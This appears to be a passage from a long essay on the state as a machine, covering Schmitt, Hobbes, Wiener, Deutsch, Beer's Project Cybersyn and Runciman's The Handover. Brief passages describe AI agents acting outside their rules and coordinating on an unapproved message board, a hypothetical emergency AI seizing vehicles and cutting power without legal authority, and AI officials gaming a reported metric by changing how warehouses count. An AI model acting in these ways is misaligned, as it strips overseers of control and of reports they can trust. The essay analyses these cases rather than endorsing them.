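Schmitt also thought myth and machine were rivals, so a state could recover its authority by reviving the myth of the Leviathan. McCormick disagrees. In Hobbes's *Introduction* people build the giant and then stand in awe of it, so the myth depends on the construction. He adds that the Nazis combined the two, producing their cult of the leader with film, loudspeakers and mass rallies. The art historian Horst Bredekamp similarly regards the book's engraved title page as part of the theory. Hobbes thought people kept their covenants only if a visible power held them in awe, and since nobody can see a state, he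 gave his readers a picture of one. Schmitt blamed the failure of this form of government on Hobbes's choice of animal, because readers could not forget that the Leviathan of the Bible is a terrifying monster, but that seems too small a cause.

The events of 1932 and 1933 fit Schmitt's account badly. On 20 July 1932 the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, used the president's emergency powers to remove the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest of the German states, and so gained control of its police. Schmitt defended the takeover in court. Six months later Hitler came to power, and Hermann Göring took charge of the same police and turned them on the Nazis' opponents. The president's office, which Schmitt had recommended as a neutral guardian above the parties, made this possible, and freedom of conscience had very little to do with it. The jurist Hans Kelsen had asked what would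 stop such a guardian from joining in the conflict, and McCormick finds that Schmitt never had an answer.

Schmitt's remedy also removes the reason for having a state. In Hobbes's theory, people obey the state in return for protection and keep the right to defend their own lives. McCormick points out that if the state alone judges what counts as danger, subjects have given up their means of protecting themselves without any guarantee in return. Locke had made the same objection to absolute monarchy.

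### Is a legal order as neutral as a waterworks?

The Nazis had to alter the German state before they could use it, so it was not a neutral instrument. The law of March 1933 that let Hitler govern without parliament needed a two-thirds majority, and the Nazis arrested Communist deputies or drove them into hiding before the vote. In April they passed a law to dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents. In December the supreme court acquitted four of the five men accused of burning down the Reichstag, and the government responded by creating a new court for political cases.

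A legal order is therefore harder for some holders to use than for others, because its rules give powers to people who can refuse to use them as asked. But resistance was weak, and most judges and officials stayed in their posts and applied the new laws as they had applied the old. Schmitt was right that the habit of treating any properly issued command as law made this easier. He underrated the importance of the rules for issuing commands, and of who is left to object when somebody breaks them.

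An apparatus staffed by AI systems would come much closer to Schmitt's description. A new government could change the instructions of a tax office run by AI agents in an afternoon, but it could not replace a whole civil service in a day. The agents would have no private belief in Hobbes's sense, unless their developers had trained them to be reluctant about certain orders. States have depended on officials and soldiers who might refuse to cooperate, and an apparatus that never refuses is worth more to whoever seizes it. This is a reason to care more about who can seize it, and perhaps to value some inefficiency.

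Belief would also lose some of the natural protection Hobbes thought it had, because a government with software that reads its citizens' messages and purchases can make a fair guess at what they think. It still cannot see their thoughts, and it will often guess wrong, but a person it wrongly suspects may suffer as much as if the guess were right. Hobbes himself called it an error to extend the law, which governs actions, to people's thoughts.

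These systems are not wholly neutral either, because somebody decided what they would refuse, which cases they would treat as suspicious and whose convenience they would put first. If a private firm made those choices, it is an indirect power in Schmitt's sense, because it influences what the state does to people without having to answer for it.

### Who decides on the exception?

Schmitt's best-known sentence opens *Political Theology* (1922): "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By an exception he meant an emergency so serious that the normal rules no longer fit. The law cannot list every such emergency in advance, so somebody has to judge when to set the rules aside. Schmitt thought that whoever makes that judgment holds the highest power in a state, whatever its constitution says.

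In a 1965 essay, Schmitt considered whether a machine could make a real decision. The essay is available in English from Endnotes as *Remarks And Notes On Recent Interpretations Of Leviathan*. *Automatic Leviathan* (Guilhot, 2020) places it in an argument with the sociologist Helmut Schelsky, who held that modern technical systems dictate their own solutions, so that politicians only appear to decide. Schmitt granted that such systems supply answers, but thought it naive to call a change of traffic lights a decision. He argued that no machine could go beyond its own premises and ask Hobbes's question *quis judicabit?* ("who will judge?"), and that the real decision belonged to whoever programmed the machine and chose what to ask it. He had also changed his mind about Hobbes, and now praised him for keeping the soul of the state outside its mechanical body.

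Guilhot objects that Schmitt drew the line between decision and machine in the wrong place. The design of a system both extends an earlier decision and hides it. Engineers who give a main road a longer green light have decided whose time matters more. Their choice takes effect every time the lights change, though drivers see only a signal. Likewise, in Robodebt, one choice about averaging was repeated in hundreds of thousands of letters.

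A second, more recent objection is that an AI agent can ask who has the authority to decide, and can report that a case falls outside its rules. It may even act outside them, as the agents that METR investigated did. A defender of Schmitt would say that asking a question or breaking a rule is not the same as deciding on the exception, which also requires others to treat the result as binding.

Suppose a port city puts an AI system in charge of its emergency services. Under one rule, the system must evacuate the riverside when the water passes six metres. Here Schmitt is plainly right, because whoever chose six metres made the decision. One night a chemical tanker burns beside the hospital, and no rule covers it. The system closes the bridges, takes over the bus company's vehicles and cuts the power to half the city. The law gives nobody these powers, but everyone complies. The programmers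 cannot have decided this, since they never imagined it. The city council decided only to let the system respond to the unforeseen, so if anyone judged that the rules should give way that night, it was the system.

In *Dictatorship* (1921), Schmitt distinguished sovereign from commissarial dictators. A higher authority appoints a commissarial dictator to deal with an emergency, as the Romans did, and the dictator must step down afterwards. The port's system looks like a commissarial dictator. It can decide on an exception without being sovereign, as long as somebody else can end its commission.

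Urbanomic's *The State as Simulation*, an extract from the chapter "Automaticity and the Mystery of State", takes a more radical view, describing Hobbes's state as "the very literal construction of an artificial intelligence", with a will distinct from its sovereign's. On that view, an artificial thing has been deciding on exceptions since 1651, and the port's system would be only a newer example. But Hobbes's state can will nothing except through the man or assembly that represents it. When it suspends a law, its subjects can at least name whoever suspended it. The port's citizens could name the council that appointed the system, and the council could dismiss the system if it still had staff who could do the work.

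## Government as a system steered by feedback

The port's emergency system would need to correct itself, which Hobbes's watch cannot do. A watch that runs slow keeps running slow until somebody adjusts it, because nothing inside it compares the hands with the sun. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, turns on the heating if the room is too cold, and then measures again. It relies on feedback, which is information about the results of past action, used to correct the next action. During the Second World War engineers used feedback to aim guns at aircraft. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of control and communication in animals and machines "cybernetics", from the Greek word for a steersman.

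### Dubarle's governing machine

Within weeks of the publication of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar and philosopher, asked whether a machine of the kind it described could govern. In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) calls Dubarle's review in *Le Monde* of 28 December 1948 the first account devoted to the new science. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the review.

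Dubarle began with what machines could already do. One calculated the path of a shell in thirty seconds, which was less time than the shell took to land. A skilled person needed at least two days for the same calculation. Another machine predicted where an airman who knew he was under fire would be a moment later. Dubarle asked whether a machine could also collect figures on production and markets, allow for the average psychology of human beings and work out what an economy would probably do next. He then imagined a machine that covered every political decision a state makes.

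Dubarle admitted that human affairs can be predicted only as probabilities, but the same is true of a frightened airman's movements. He also thought that politics resembles a game as the mathematician John von Neumann had defined it, in which each player chooses a strategy with the others' choices in mind. A state with a governing machine would be the shrewdest player in every game and the only one coordinating them all. It could offer anyone else a choice between "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation", in Wiener's translation. Hobbes's sovereign needs a sword because some people would risk disobeying, but this state could do without force because disobedience would not be worth the risk.

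Dubarle thought this was some way off because people react to predictions, and that the delay was perhaps fortunate. The Gallup poll had just forecast the wrong winner of the American presidential election. He thought such a system could be stable under only two conditions. Either most people would be unaware of what the skilled players were doing, and those players might try to keep them unaware, or people would willingly leave decisions to a privileged few for the sake of stability. He feared a world state in which the masses could have "statistical happiness" only through deliberate injustice. Compared with that, he wrote, Hobbes's Leviathan was only a pleasant joke.

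The claim that there are only two conditions is too strong, because a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and every point above 50 in a published forecast lowers his vote by a quarter of a point. A forecast of 60 would be wrong, since he would get 57.5. A forecast of 58 would lower his vote by two points and so be correct. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that forecasts of this kind exist under fairly general conditions. The forecaster still has to know how strongly people react, and Dubarle makes the better point that the strength of their reaction changes as they gain experience of the game.

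His second condition is also less novel than he made it sound. People who refer their decisions to one player for the sake of stability do roughly what Hobbes's subjects do in making their covenant. The first condition would make the new Leviathan worse than the old, because Hobbes at least wanted subjects to know that they had a sovereign and why they should obey him.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised), a book for general readers. He thought the danger was that some people would use machines like Dubarle's to control the rest, or that political leaders would govern by techniques so narrow that a machine might as well have invented them. He was not afraid that Dubarle's machine would take control of humanity by itself, since it was "far too crude and imperfect" to act with anything like human purpose.

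Wiener believed that both sides in the Cold War already had a governing machine of a sort. Planners in the United States and, he suspected, the Soviet Union were applying von Neumann's theory of games to war and propaganda. The machine was a mechanical technique used by "a machine-like group of men", not a single device that made policy.

Wiener then said the same of organisations in general, including government bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations. If an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", he argued, it matters little that they are flesh and blood, because whatever is used as part of a machine is part of it. Weber had compared bureaucracy with a machine to explain why it works so well. Wiener used the comparison to argue that people get useful answers from such a machine, as from any other, only if they ask the right questions.

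Wiener illustrated this with two stories. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for two hundred pounds and receives it as a consolation payment after his son dies in a factory. Wiener thought that a machine that cannot learn would be just as literal, and that one that can learn is more like the djinnee in the bottle of the *Arabian Nights*, because it may make decisions that its owners would never have made or accepted.

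Wiener was confident that machines were too crude to dominate anyone, but he was judging the machines of his time. The agents that METR investigated in 2026, which organised themselves on a message board nobody had approved, are a reason not to share that confidence today. His warning about the people who use machines applies however capable the machines are, and it becomes more serious as they improve.

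### Deutsch on steering

Dubarle and Wiener said little about how a government corrects its course. The political scientist Karl Deutsch made that his subject in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). Deutsch taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he and Wiener became friends. According to *Karl W. Deutsch* (Taylor and Russett, 2020), Wiener came to his house every Sunday, and Deutsch's work on cybernetics owed a great deal to their conversations.

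The title of Karl Deutsch's *The Nerves of Government* recalls Hobbes's artificial man. Hobbes's nerves were reward and punishment, which pull officials into action like strings, while Deutsch's carry messages.

Deutsch, quoted at length in Powell's *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (1985), points out that the word "government" comes from the Greek for the steersman's art, and that a "governor" can be either a ruler or the device that regulates a steam engine. A steersman uses what he knows of the ship's position and how it has responded so far to decide how to turn the wheel. To steer, a government needs some imbalance that moves it to act, information about how far it is from its goal and what its last step achieved, and the ability to change what it does next.

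Deutsch thought that a government's success in steering towards a target depends on four quantities. The load is how far and how fast the target moves. The lag is the time between receiving information about the target and responding to it. The gain is how much the government changes its behaviour in each correction. The lead is how far ahead it can accurately predict the target's position. In a city short of houses, the load is the rate at which newcomers arrive, and the lag is the time it takes to count them, approve the money and build. The gain is how many houses the city builds for each one it lacks, and the lead depends on how well it can forecast next year's arrivals.

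According to Deutsch, more load or lag always makes success less likely, and more lead always makes it more likely. More gain helps only up to a point.

### A correction that arrives late

A small calculation shows where that point lies. A government wants to hold a certain amount of grain in reserve and has 20,000 tonnes too much. Every month it sells a fixed share of the surplus, or buys the same share of any shortfall, but its latest figure is always a month old. If x(t) is the surplus in month t, in thousands of tonnes, and g is the share, which is the gain, then

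x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−1)

The surplus is 20 in each of the first two months. With g = 0.5, the government sells 10 in the second month, which leaves 10. In the third month its report still shows 20, so it sells another 10 and reaches the target. But in the fourth month its report shows a surplus of 10, so it sells 5 more and falls 5 below the target.

| Month | Gain 0.5, figures a month old | Gain 1.2, figures a month old | Gain 1.2, current figures |
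|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | −4 | −4 |
| 4 | 0 | −28 | 0.8 |
| 5 | −5 | −23.2 | −0.2 |
| 6 | −5 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| 7 | −2.5 | 38.2 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 25.8 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 1.3 | −20.1 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | −51.0 | 0.0 |

With a gain of 0.5 the errors die away. With a gain of 1.2 they grow, and by the tenth month the government's corrections alone have left it 51,000 tonnes short, although no harvest has failed and nobody has miscounted. With the same gain but up-to-date figures, the government would be almost exactly on target by the fifth month.

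Solutions in which the surplus changes by the same factor r each month show the dividing line. Substituting r^t for x(t) gives r² − r + g = 0. When the gain g is more than a quarter, the two values of r are complex numbers, so the surplus swings above and below the target, and the swings change in size by a factor of √g each month. They shrink if g is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. If g is exactly 1, the surplus repeats the cycle 20, 20, 0, −20, −20, 0 forever. A gain of a quarter or less brings the surplus down without overshoot.

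The longer the lag, the lower the limit on the gain. With current figures, the system eventually settles at any gain below 2, but with figures two months old the limit drops to about 0.62. The same policy can therefore be sensible in a country with prompt statistics and harmful in one with slow statistics.

The government could also solve its problem with arithmetic. It knows what it sold last month, so a clerk could subtract that from last month's surplus to get today's. This is easy for a grain store, which changes only when the government trades, but much harder for unemployment or crime, which change for many reasons the government does not control or even know about.

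### What AI staff would change

Deutsch divided a government's lag into parts. Policymakers take time to notice a new situation and more time to decide, and consultation adds to the delay. Their orders then have to reach officials, who must change their habits before they can comply. AI agents could shorten most of these delays by reading every warehouse's records the same day, drafting orders at once and adopting new procedures without having to unlearn old ones. They could do much less to speed up moving grain or building houses.

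Consultation would also stay slow. Giving it up would be a mistake if this only made decisions faster, because people who object to a policy often know something that the records leave out. Powell mentions John Platt's argument that the checks and balances in the United States Constitution were a conscious attempt to design stabilising feedback. On this view, some of the delay in a legislature keeps the country from overcorrecting, much as a lower gain does for the grain reserve.

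Gain would probably rise as well. When a ministry sends out a new instruction, some human officials are slow, some misunderstand it and a few object, so behaviour changes less than the minister intended. A ministry can give the same instruction to every copy of an AI agent in a minute. The higher gain is safe only if information about results also arrives faster. Robodebt multiplied the number of cases about fiftyfold, while the tribunal's rulings had no effect on the formula for years.

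Feedback does not choose the target. In the calculation, the target is only the zero from which the surplus or shortfall is measured. If ministers decided to store half the grain that a bad harvest would require, a government that responded without any lag would keep the reserve at that level, and it would still be too small. Wiener distinguished "know-how" from "know-what", which means knowing what our purposes should be. He gave the example of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano because the mechanism fascinated him, though he had no particular interest in the music.

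A system that learns can also change the goal without anyone deciding to change it. Wiener distinguished constraints, which fix part of a machine's behaviour, from preferences, which only make some behaviour more likely. He wrote that if the designers of a learning chess machine do not build in the rules as constraints, it may turn "without notice" into a machine that does something else entirely. AI officials rewarded for keeping the reported surplus near zero might learn to change how the warehouses count.

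### Learning, and the power not to

Deutsch thought that goals change in several ways. They can drift as the beliefs of a population or the membership of its elite change, and some organisations regularly revise their goals in the light of results. Sometimes a state has to rebuild itself to pursue a new goal. Deutsch called its ability to do so without destroying itself its learning capacity, and thought this depended on how many uncommitted resources it had compared with what the new problem demanded. A farm ministry that has committed all its staff and money to wheat can do little when a disease destroys the crop. AI agents might help, because a ministry could switch them to potatoes the same afternoon, but it couldn't switch its silos and tractors so easily.

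*Practising Politics with Alert Senses* (Senghaas, 2012), an essay in memory of Deutsch, lists six symptoms by which he recognised failures of learning. A state may lose the means to overcome obstacles around it, receive less and less information from outside, or stop checking its own actions. It may also lose its memory, or its ability to rearrange itself in part or fundamentally. Deutsch found the loss of outside information in the Soviet Union, which he called "all mouth and no ear", according to Taylor and Russett.

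Senghaas also quotes Deutsch's definition of power as "the ability to afford not to learn". The only shop on an island has this power because it can keep stocking the wrong goods, whereas a shop with competitors would have to change them or close. Robodebt fits the definition. The department could ignore the tribunal because losing an appeal did it very little harm, and the people harmed by the mistake could not make it stop. What Davies calls an accountability sink gives an organisation this power, whether or not anybody wants it.

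Deutsch's definition of power is incomplete, because a hermit with a vegetable garden can also get by without learning much about the world, and he has no power over anyone. Deutsch seems instead to have identified an effect of power. People who have it can put off changing their minds for longer than others can, so their errors last longer and may be very large by the time anything forces them to notice. Shorter lags would not fix this, since the department already had the information it chose not to use.

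### Beer's viable system

The British management consultant Stafford Beer wanted to design organisations that had to learn. From the 1950s he looked to the human nervous system for a way to keep a firm stable without taking away the freedom of its parts. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972) he set out what became the viable system model, which lists the functions any organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. He called these functions Systems One to Five.

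System One is the operations. Each mill buys cotton, makes cloth and decides for itself how to run its looms. System Two stops the mills from disrupting one another. If all ten order dye when it is scarce and cancel when it is plentiful, they will cause the same kind of swings as in the grain reserve. A shared timetable for orders reduces these swings. System Three manages the industry as it is today. It divides the cotton and money among the mills, agrees what each will deliver and sends auditors to check what happens on the factory floor.

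System Four looks outwards and ahead. It studies foreign prices, new machines and the chance that a supplier will cut the country off. System Five decides the industry's purpose, such as making cheap clothing for people at home or exports that earn foreign currency. It also settles disputes between the people in System Three, who usually want to keep the mills running steadily, and those in System Four, who usually want to change them.

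Beer held that every viable system contains other viable systems and sits inside a larger one. Each mill and each workshop within it therefore has its own five functions, and the textile industry as a whole is one operation in the national economy. A problem should go first to the people closest to it. If they don't solve it within an agreed time, an alarm passes to the next level up, and so on until somebody deals with it.

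Deutsch's goals and Hobbes's sovereign belong in System Five, but the model does not specify who should fill it. In November 1971 Beer explained the model to the president of Chile, Salvador Allende, drawing it on paper one level at a time. Beer had meant to say that System Five was the president, but by his account Allende saw it and said, "At last, the people."

### Project Cybersyn

Allende, elected in 1970, was trying to make Chile socialist without breaking its constitution. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the most important industries, and it had to run them. The historian Eden Medina describes how it turned to Beer in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). Her essay *Project Cybersyn*, adapted from the book, says that Fernando Flores, who at 28 held the third-highest post in the state development agency, wrote to Beer. According to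 Metaphorum's *The Cybersyn Project*, Beer received the letter on 13 July 1971 and arrived in Chile that November.

The project eventually had four parts. The first was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines or radio links. The national telecommunications company already had 400 of them in storage, which helped because the United States was quietly blocking Chile's credit and imports were expensive. The second was software that ran on the one computer Beer could use. It analyzed production figures from the factories and estimated whether an unusual figure was a temporary deviation, a sudden lasting change or the start of a trend. The third was a simulator that let ministers try out long-term policies.

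The fourth part was an operations room in Santiago, with seven swivel chairs and screens on the walls. Users pressed buttons in the armrests instead of typing, and the screens mostly showed slides that staff had drawn by hand. Beer called the room "a control machine comprising men and artifacts in symbiotic relationship" and did not want people to think of it as a room full of interesting equipment.

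Beer's early reports promised economic control in real time, but each firm could send its data only once a day, according to a passage by Medina quoted in iRevolutions' *Project Cybersyn* (2009). Daily data was still a great improvement on printed reports based on monthly or yearly figures, and a one-day lag would have been short enough for most factories.

The network's real test came in October 1972, when thousands of truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The government used the telex machines to find out which roads were open, track its own trucks, and send fuel and raw materials where people most needed them. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Twenty machines ran at once in the command centre, and he said "the noise was indescribable". Wikipedia's *Project Cybersyn* cites an energy official, Gustavo Silva, for the claim that the machines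 helped the government supply Santiago using only about 200 trucks while some 40,000 drivers were on strike.

Medina concludes that the network helped the government to survive. It did not end the strike, which the truck owners called off in November after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet. *Project Cybersyn*, a set of sceptical notes on Medina's book, argues that the telex network was the only useful part of the system, that telegrams would have worked as well, and that the government used neither the software nor the control room nor any cybernetic principle in the strike. It seems right that only the telex network was useful. Denying that the government used any cybernetic principle is a little harsh, because redirecting trucks based on the day's reports of blocked roads is feedback with a short lag, though dispatchers had been doing that long before anyone called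 it cybernetics.

The rest of the system remained unfinished. The first trial results came from temporary software in March 1972. For the permanent version, Chilean researchers had to study every nationalised firm, choose what to measure and decide which values were normal. The simulator was at an early stage that spring. The team built a prototype of the operations room, which Allende visited at the end of 1972, but managers never ran the economy from it.

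Flores came to think even a complete system would not have been enough. Cybersyn could report a shortage, but it could not lower inflation, restore foreign credit, raise the price of copper or prevent a coup. In Deutsch's terms, the government had shortened its lag a little while its load grew enormously, and it had fewer and fewer uncommitted resources to respond with.

### Participation or control

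Beer drew the opposite conclusion from the strike and wanted to extend the system to distribution and consumption. He also insisted that workers should control it and build the models of their own factories, arguing that nobody knows a plant better than the person who has spent his life working in it. In a February 1973 lecture, he said he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power".

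Others saw the project as a tool for central control. In January 1973 the British newspaper The Observer reported on it under the headline "Chile Run by Computer". Much later, Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* said its purpose was to let powerful men make decisions about production, labour and transport using up-to-the-minute information from the factory floor.

Beer's design supports his description of it better than his critics allow. Under his rules, a factory would have had time to solve its own problem before anyone above it heard, which is more freedom than most branch managers have. But nothing in the equipment enforced those rules. If somebody in Santiago had asked, the telex line that carried an alarm after a week could have carried it at once. Operations researchers chose what to measure, rather than the workers Beer had in mind. From the beginning,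 he had also hoped for a government in which "competent information is free to act", with expert knowledge in place of bureaucratic politics. Such a government may offer little freedom to a worker who disagrees with the experts.

The government used the network from a command centre in the only emergency that tested it. That was reasonable with the roads blocked, and it is weak evidence of how Cybersyn would have worked in quieter times. But it does suggest that a system designed for both central and local control will tend towards central control in a crisis, when the people at the centre can most easily justify not waiting for local decisions.

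On 11 September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew Allende's government. Allende died that day, and the project ended with his presidency. Schmitt had called the state a technically neutral instrument that works for whoever holds it. Chile's new rulers could use the army, the police and the telephones, but they had little use for a system for managing nationalised firms because they began returning those firms to private owners.

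## The claim that states and corporations were the first handover of power to machines

Beer wanted to give the Chilean state a machine to help it steer, whereas Runciman thinks the state was already a machine. He discussed the comparison between states, corporations and AI with AI researchers in a 2017 conference talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines*, and made it the basis of his 2023 book, *The Handover*. He argues there that people, having first handed power to states and corporations, may be handing it to artificial agents a second time with AI.

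### The argument

Runciman starts with an exercise from management training. A team has to cross a carpet that stands for a river full of sharks, using a few sheets of paper as islands, and the gaps are too wide for anybody to cross alone. The team needs a collective body, because its members have to help one another across, and something like a collective mind, because they have to agree on a plan. Many groups lack one or the other. The migrant workers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar supplied physical labour but had no say in the plans. A team of architects can agree on plans without risking their bodies.

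Runciman considers a state an agent because it can act, regardless of its intelligence, so he can concede that it is no smarter than its members. Through the state, ministers of ordinary ability can start a war or set up a pension scheme that still pays out a century later, which a genius working alone could not do. Gideon Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker review of the book, *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, quotes a passage that compares the state to a set of dice. Dice, like Hobbes's arbitrator, settle a question whether or not the answer is right.

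Runciman argues that modern states and corporations also resemble machines in that people can copy them. Rome lasted longer than any state that exists today, but he does not count it as a robot, because ways of governing were very hard to transfer from one ancient people to another. Denmark and South Korea have little in common except their prosperity, and he infers that both follow a modern blueprint that works regardless of the people and place.

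People have let these machines make decisions that bind everyone, above all about war and public debt. A citizen who opposed a war still has to help pay for it, and so may her grandchildren. Runciman argues that people got longer and richer lives in return. Futurists use "the Singularity" to mean a moment, perhaps soon, when AI will change what it is like to be human. Runciman calls the transformation of the past two centuries the First Singularity, and he calls the one AI may bring the Second.

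States and corporations also paid for the computers and research that made AI possible, so AI is arriving in a world that they already run. Runciman therefore expects relations among states, corporations and AI systems to decide people's future, more than any contest between humans and machines. States and corporations may compete to control AI, but they may also cooperate with it and leave human beings out. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a sympathetic review, Smith takes the book to mean that states and corporations will be the best means of restraining AI, and that people therefore have to repair them first.

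### Earlier versions of the idea

The American historian of technology Lewis Mumford had already described a machine made of people in *The Myth of the Machine* (1967). He called it the "megamachine" and traced it to the kings who built the Egyptian pyramids some 4,500 years ago. Overseers gave each gang one small task, scribes kept the accounts, and people obeyed because the king claimed to be divine. The same organisation could dig canals or fight a war, depending on its orders. Runciman also uses the pyramid gangs as an example of a collective body without a mind. He calls them slaves, but archaeologists who have excavated their town at Giza now think most were Egyptians doing labour service.

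Mumford's account raises two difficulties for *The Handover*. It places the first machine made of people more than four thousand years before Hobbes, and in it the king takes the labourers he wants, so nobody hands anything over.

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) came closer to Runciman's view of companies. He used a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A corporation fits, and he also thought it intelligent. It keeps its knowledge in files and in its employees' heads, and it draws conclusions through its business procedures. He denied that it has a conscience or an imagination, and wanted lawyers to say "legal agent" instead of "legal person". This is nearly the reverse of Runciman's concession, since Kuipers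 was readier to call a corporation intelligent than to call it a person.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi had the idea of a past Singularity first. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he wrote that it is what people call the Industrial Revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and the political scientist Henry Farrell describe AI as another stage of an industrial revolution that is still going on. In his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell writes that the inhuman systems that began it were the market and bureaucracy. Nobody in a wheat market decides the price of bread. If markets caused most of the change, then much of what happened was not a handover to an agent.

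### What "artificial" means

Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman's armchair politics*, complains that Runciman's book about artificial bodies never properly defines "artificial" and seems to use it for anything collective. That is not quite fair, because Runciman treats crowds as natural. In lines Eagleton quotes, they form and disperse like herds of animals or rainstorms. A group becomes artificial when it has a settled way of making decisions and somebody to carry them out.

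That definition is still broad enough to include the five neighbours who clear a stream, though they are not much like a machine. Runciman's argument depends on "artificial" meaning different things at different points. The state has to be an agent to start a war, a person to owe a debt, and a machine to run no matter who staffs it.

In Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*, Donoghue objects to comparing states and corporations with AI. He argues that states and corporations consist of human beings and cannot exist without them, whereas AI increasingly operates independently of the people who made it. Runciman anticipates this objection in his introduction. He grants that it seems odd to call something made of people a machine, but thinks nobody can explain what states and corporations have done by adding up the thoughts and actions of their members. He also has a practical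 reason for his view, because people who see only themselves in a state are likely to excuse its choices.

The case of the three judges, whose verdict contradicts their majority votes on the separate issues, supports him on the first point, and so do dismissals. Kuipers noted that Apple could not have fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. He compared the managers' quarrel to the way neurons in a brain excite and inhibit one another until one signal dominates.

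On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Days later, in *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (Lewis and Runciman, 2023), Runciman said it was a bit like Altman being fired by ChatGPT, because the company's unusual structure let a handful of board members remove the most famous man in the industry. Altman had his job back within a week, after most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Runciman's explanation fits the dismissal very well, but Altman's return had more to do with the people in the company than with its structure.

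### Can people copy a state?

Donoghue calls the comparison of Denmark with South Korea "startlingly stupid". That is too harsh, but the example is weak because Runciman picked two countries that had succeeded. A blueprint that works anywhere should also work in countries that weren't picked for their success. South Sudan became independent in 2011 with a constitution, ministries, a central bank and a seat at the United Nations, and by the end of 2013 it was in a civil war. Runciman admits that copying is harder than it looks. But if the copy works only where people already trust the officials, or where the officials already know their jobs, then the machine does depend on who staffs it.

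Japan is a better example for him. After 1868 its new rulers sent missions abroad and modelled their navy on Britain's, their police on France's and their constitution largely on Prussia's. None of those countries had to conquer Japan first, and within forty years the new state was strong enough to defeat Russia.

Eagleton doubts that copying is new, and asks whether feudalism did not also cover vast parts of the globe. Runciman could answer that feudal ties were personal. A vassal swore loyalty to a particular lord, and when either died somebody had to swear again, so feudalism spread as a habit, not as an organisation that could outlive its members. That answer does not work for the monasteries. The Cistercian order, founded in Burgundy in 1098, had some five hundred abbeys a century later, from Scotland to Syria. All were supposed to keep the same rule, use the same books and send their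 abbots to the same annual meeting. Centuries earlier, Rome had given towns in Spain charters that were nearly identical except for the town's name.

Ancient and medieval people could therefore copy organisations too, so replicability doesn't distinguish modern organisations as sharply as Runciman suggests. The difference is probably that a wider range of people can copy modern ones. An abbey needed a mother house and monks who shared a faith, whereas anyone who can pay a registration fee can now start a company, and a country's enemies can copy its army.

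The other half of the claim, that the machine runs no matter who staffs it, conflicts with Runciman's remark to Lewis that Donald Trump was dangerous because he was "hyperpersonalizing the impersonal machine". If a president can do that, then the state, unlike most machines, stays impersonal only as long as its officials refuse favours and follow the rules.

### Longer and richer lives

The change was clearly large. In *Contours of the World Economy* (2007), the economist Angus Maddison estimated that world output per person, in dollars of constant value, was about $470 in the year 1 and about $570 in 1500. The table gives his figures for later years, rounded, beside estimates of world life expectancy at birth from the historian James Riley up to 1913 and from the United Nations after that.

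| Year | Output per person | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | $670 | 29 |
| 1870 | $870 | 30 |
| 1913 | $1,530 | 34 |
| 1950 | $2,110 | 46 |
| 2003 | $6,520 | 67 |

Output per person grew by about 0.01 per cent a year between the year 1 and 1500, and by about 1.25 per cent a year between 1820 and 2003. Life expectancy has since passed 73, so Runciman is right that it has more than doubled. Around four in ten children used to die before they were five, so the earlier average of 29 does not mean that most adults died at that age. Much of the gain comes from more children surviving.

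The dates are harder to fit to his explanation. He places the beginnings of the modern state in the seventeenth century, and England had one by 1700, with a national debt and a permanent army. But the historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield put English life expectancy at about 37 in 1701 and only about 40 in 1851, so the state did not lengthen lives much in that century and a half.

Corporations fit the dates better. The economist Brad DeLong, quoted in Strange Loop Canon's *Slouching Towards Utopia*, dates the escape from poverty to about 1870 and links it to globalisation, the industrial research laboratory and the modern corporation, which arrived together. Before then, he says, the welfare of a typical person in the richer countries had barely doubled in 120 years, because population grew nearly as fast as output. DeLong, in *As Cosma Shalizi Says the Singularity*, treats the years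 from 1750 to 1870 as the stage that opened up the possibilities.

That earlier stage did not need corporations. Most British cotton mills belonged to families or partnerships, and from 1720 to 1825 an Act of Parliament made it difficult to form a company with tradable shares. Canals and railways did need companies, because they cost more than a few partners could raise.

Runciman's best evidence comes from public health. In the hot summer of 1858 the Thames stank so badly that Parliament let London's Metropolitan Board of Works borrow £3 million for new sewers, to be repaid over decades from local taxes. No family firm could have borrowed against taxes that people not yet born would pay, or dug up other people's streets. The engineers needed the power to bind the future, which is the power Runciman says people handed over.

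Economists disagree about how many lives waterworks and sewers saved. David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in mortality in large American cities in the early twentieth century. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later corrected and re-examined the data and found a much smaller effect. Better food and rising incomes also kept people alive, as did the knowledge that germs cause disease. A government in 1651 could have borrowed to build sewers, but it would not have had that knowledge.

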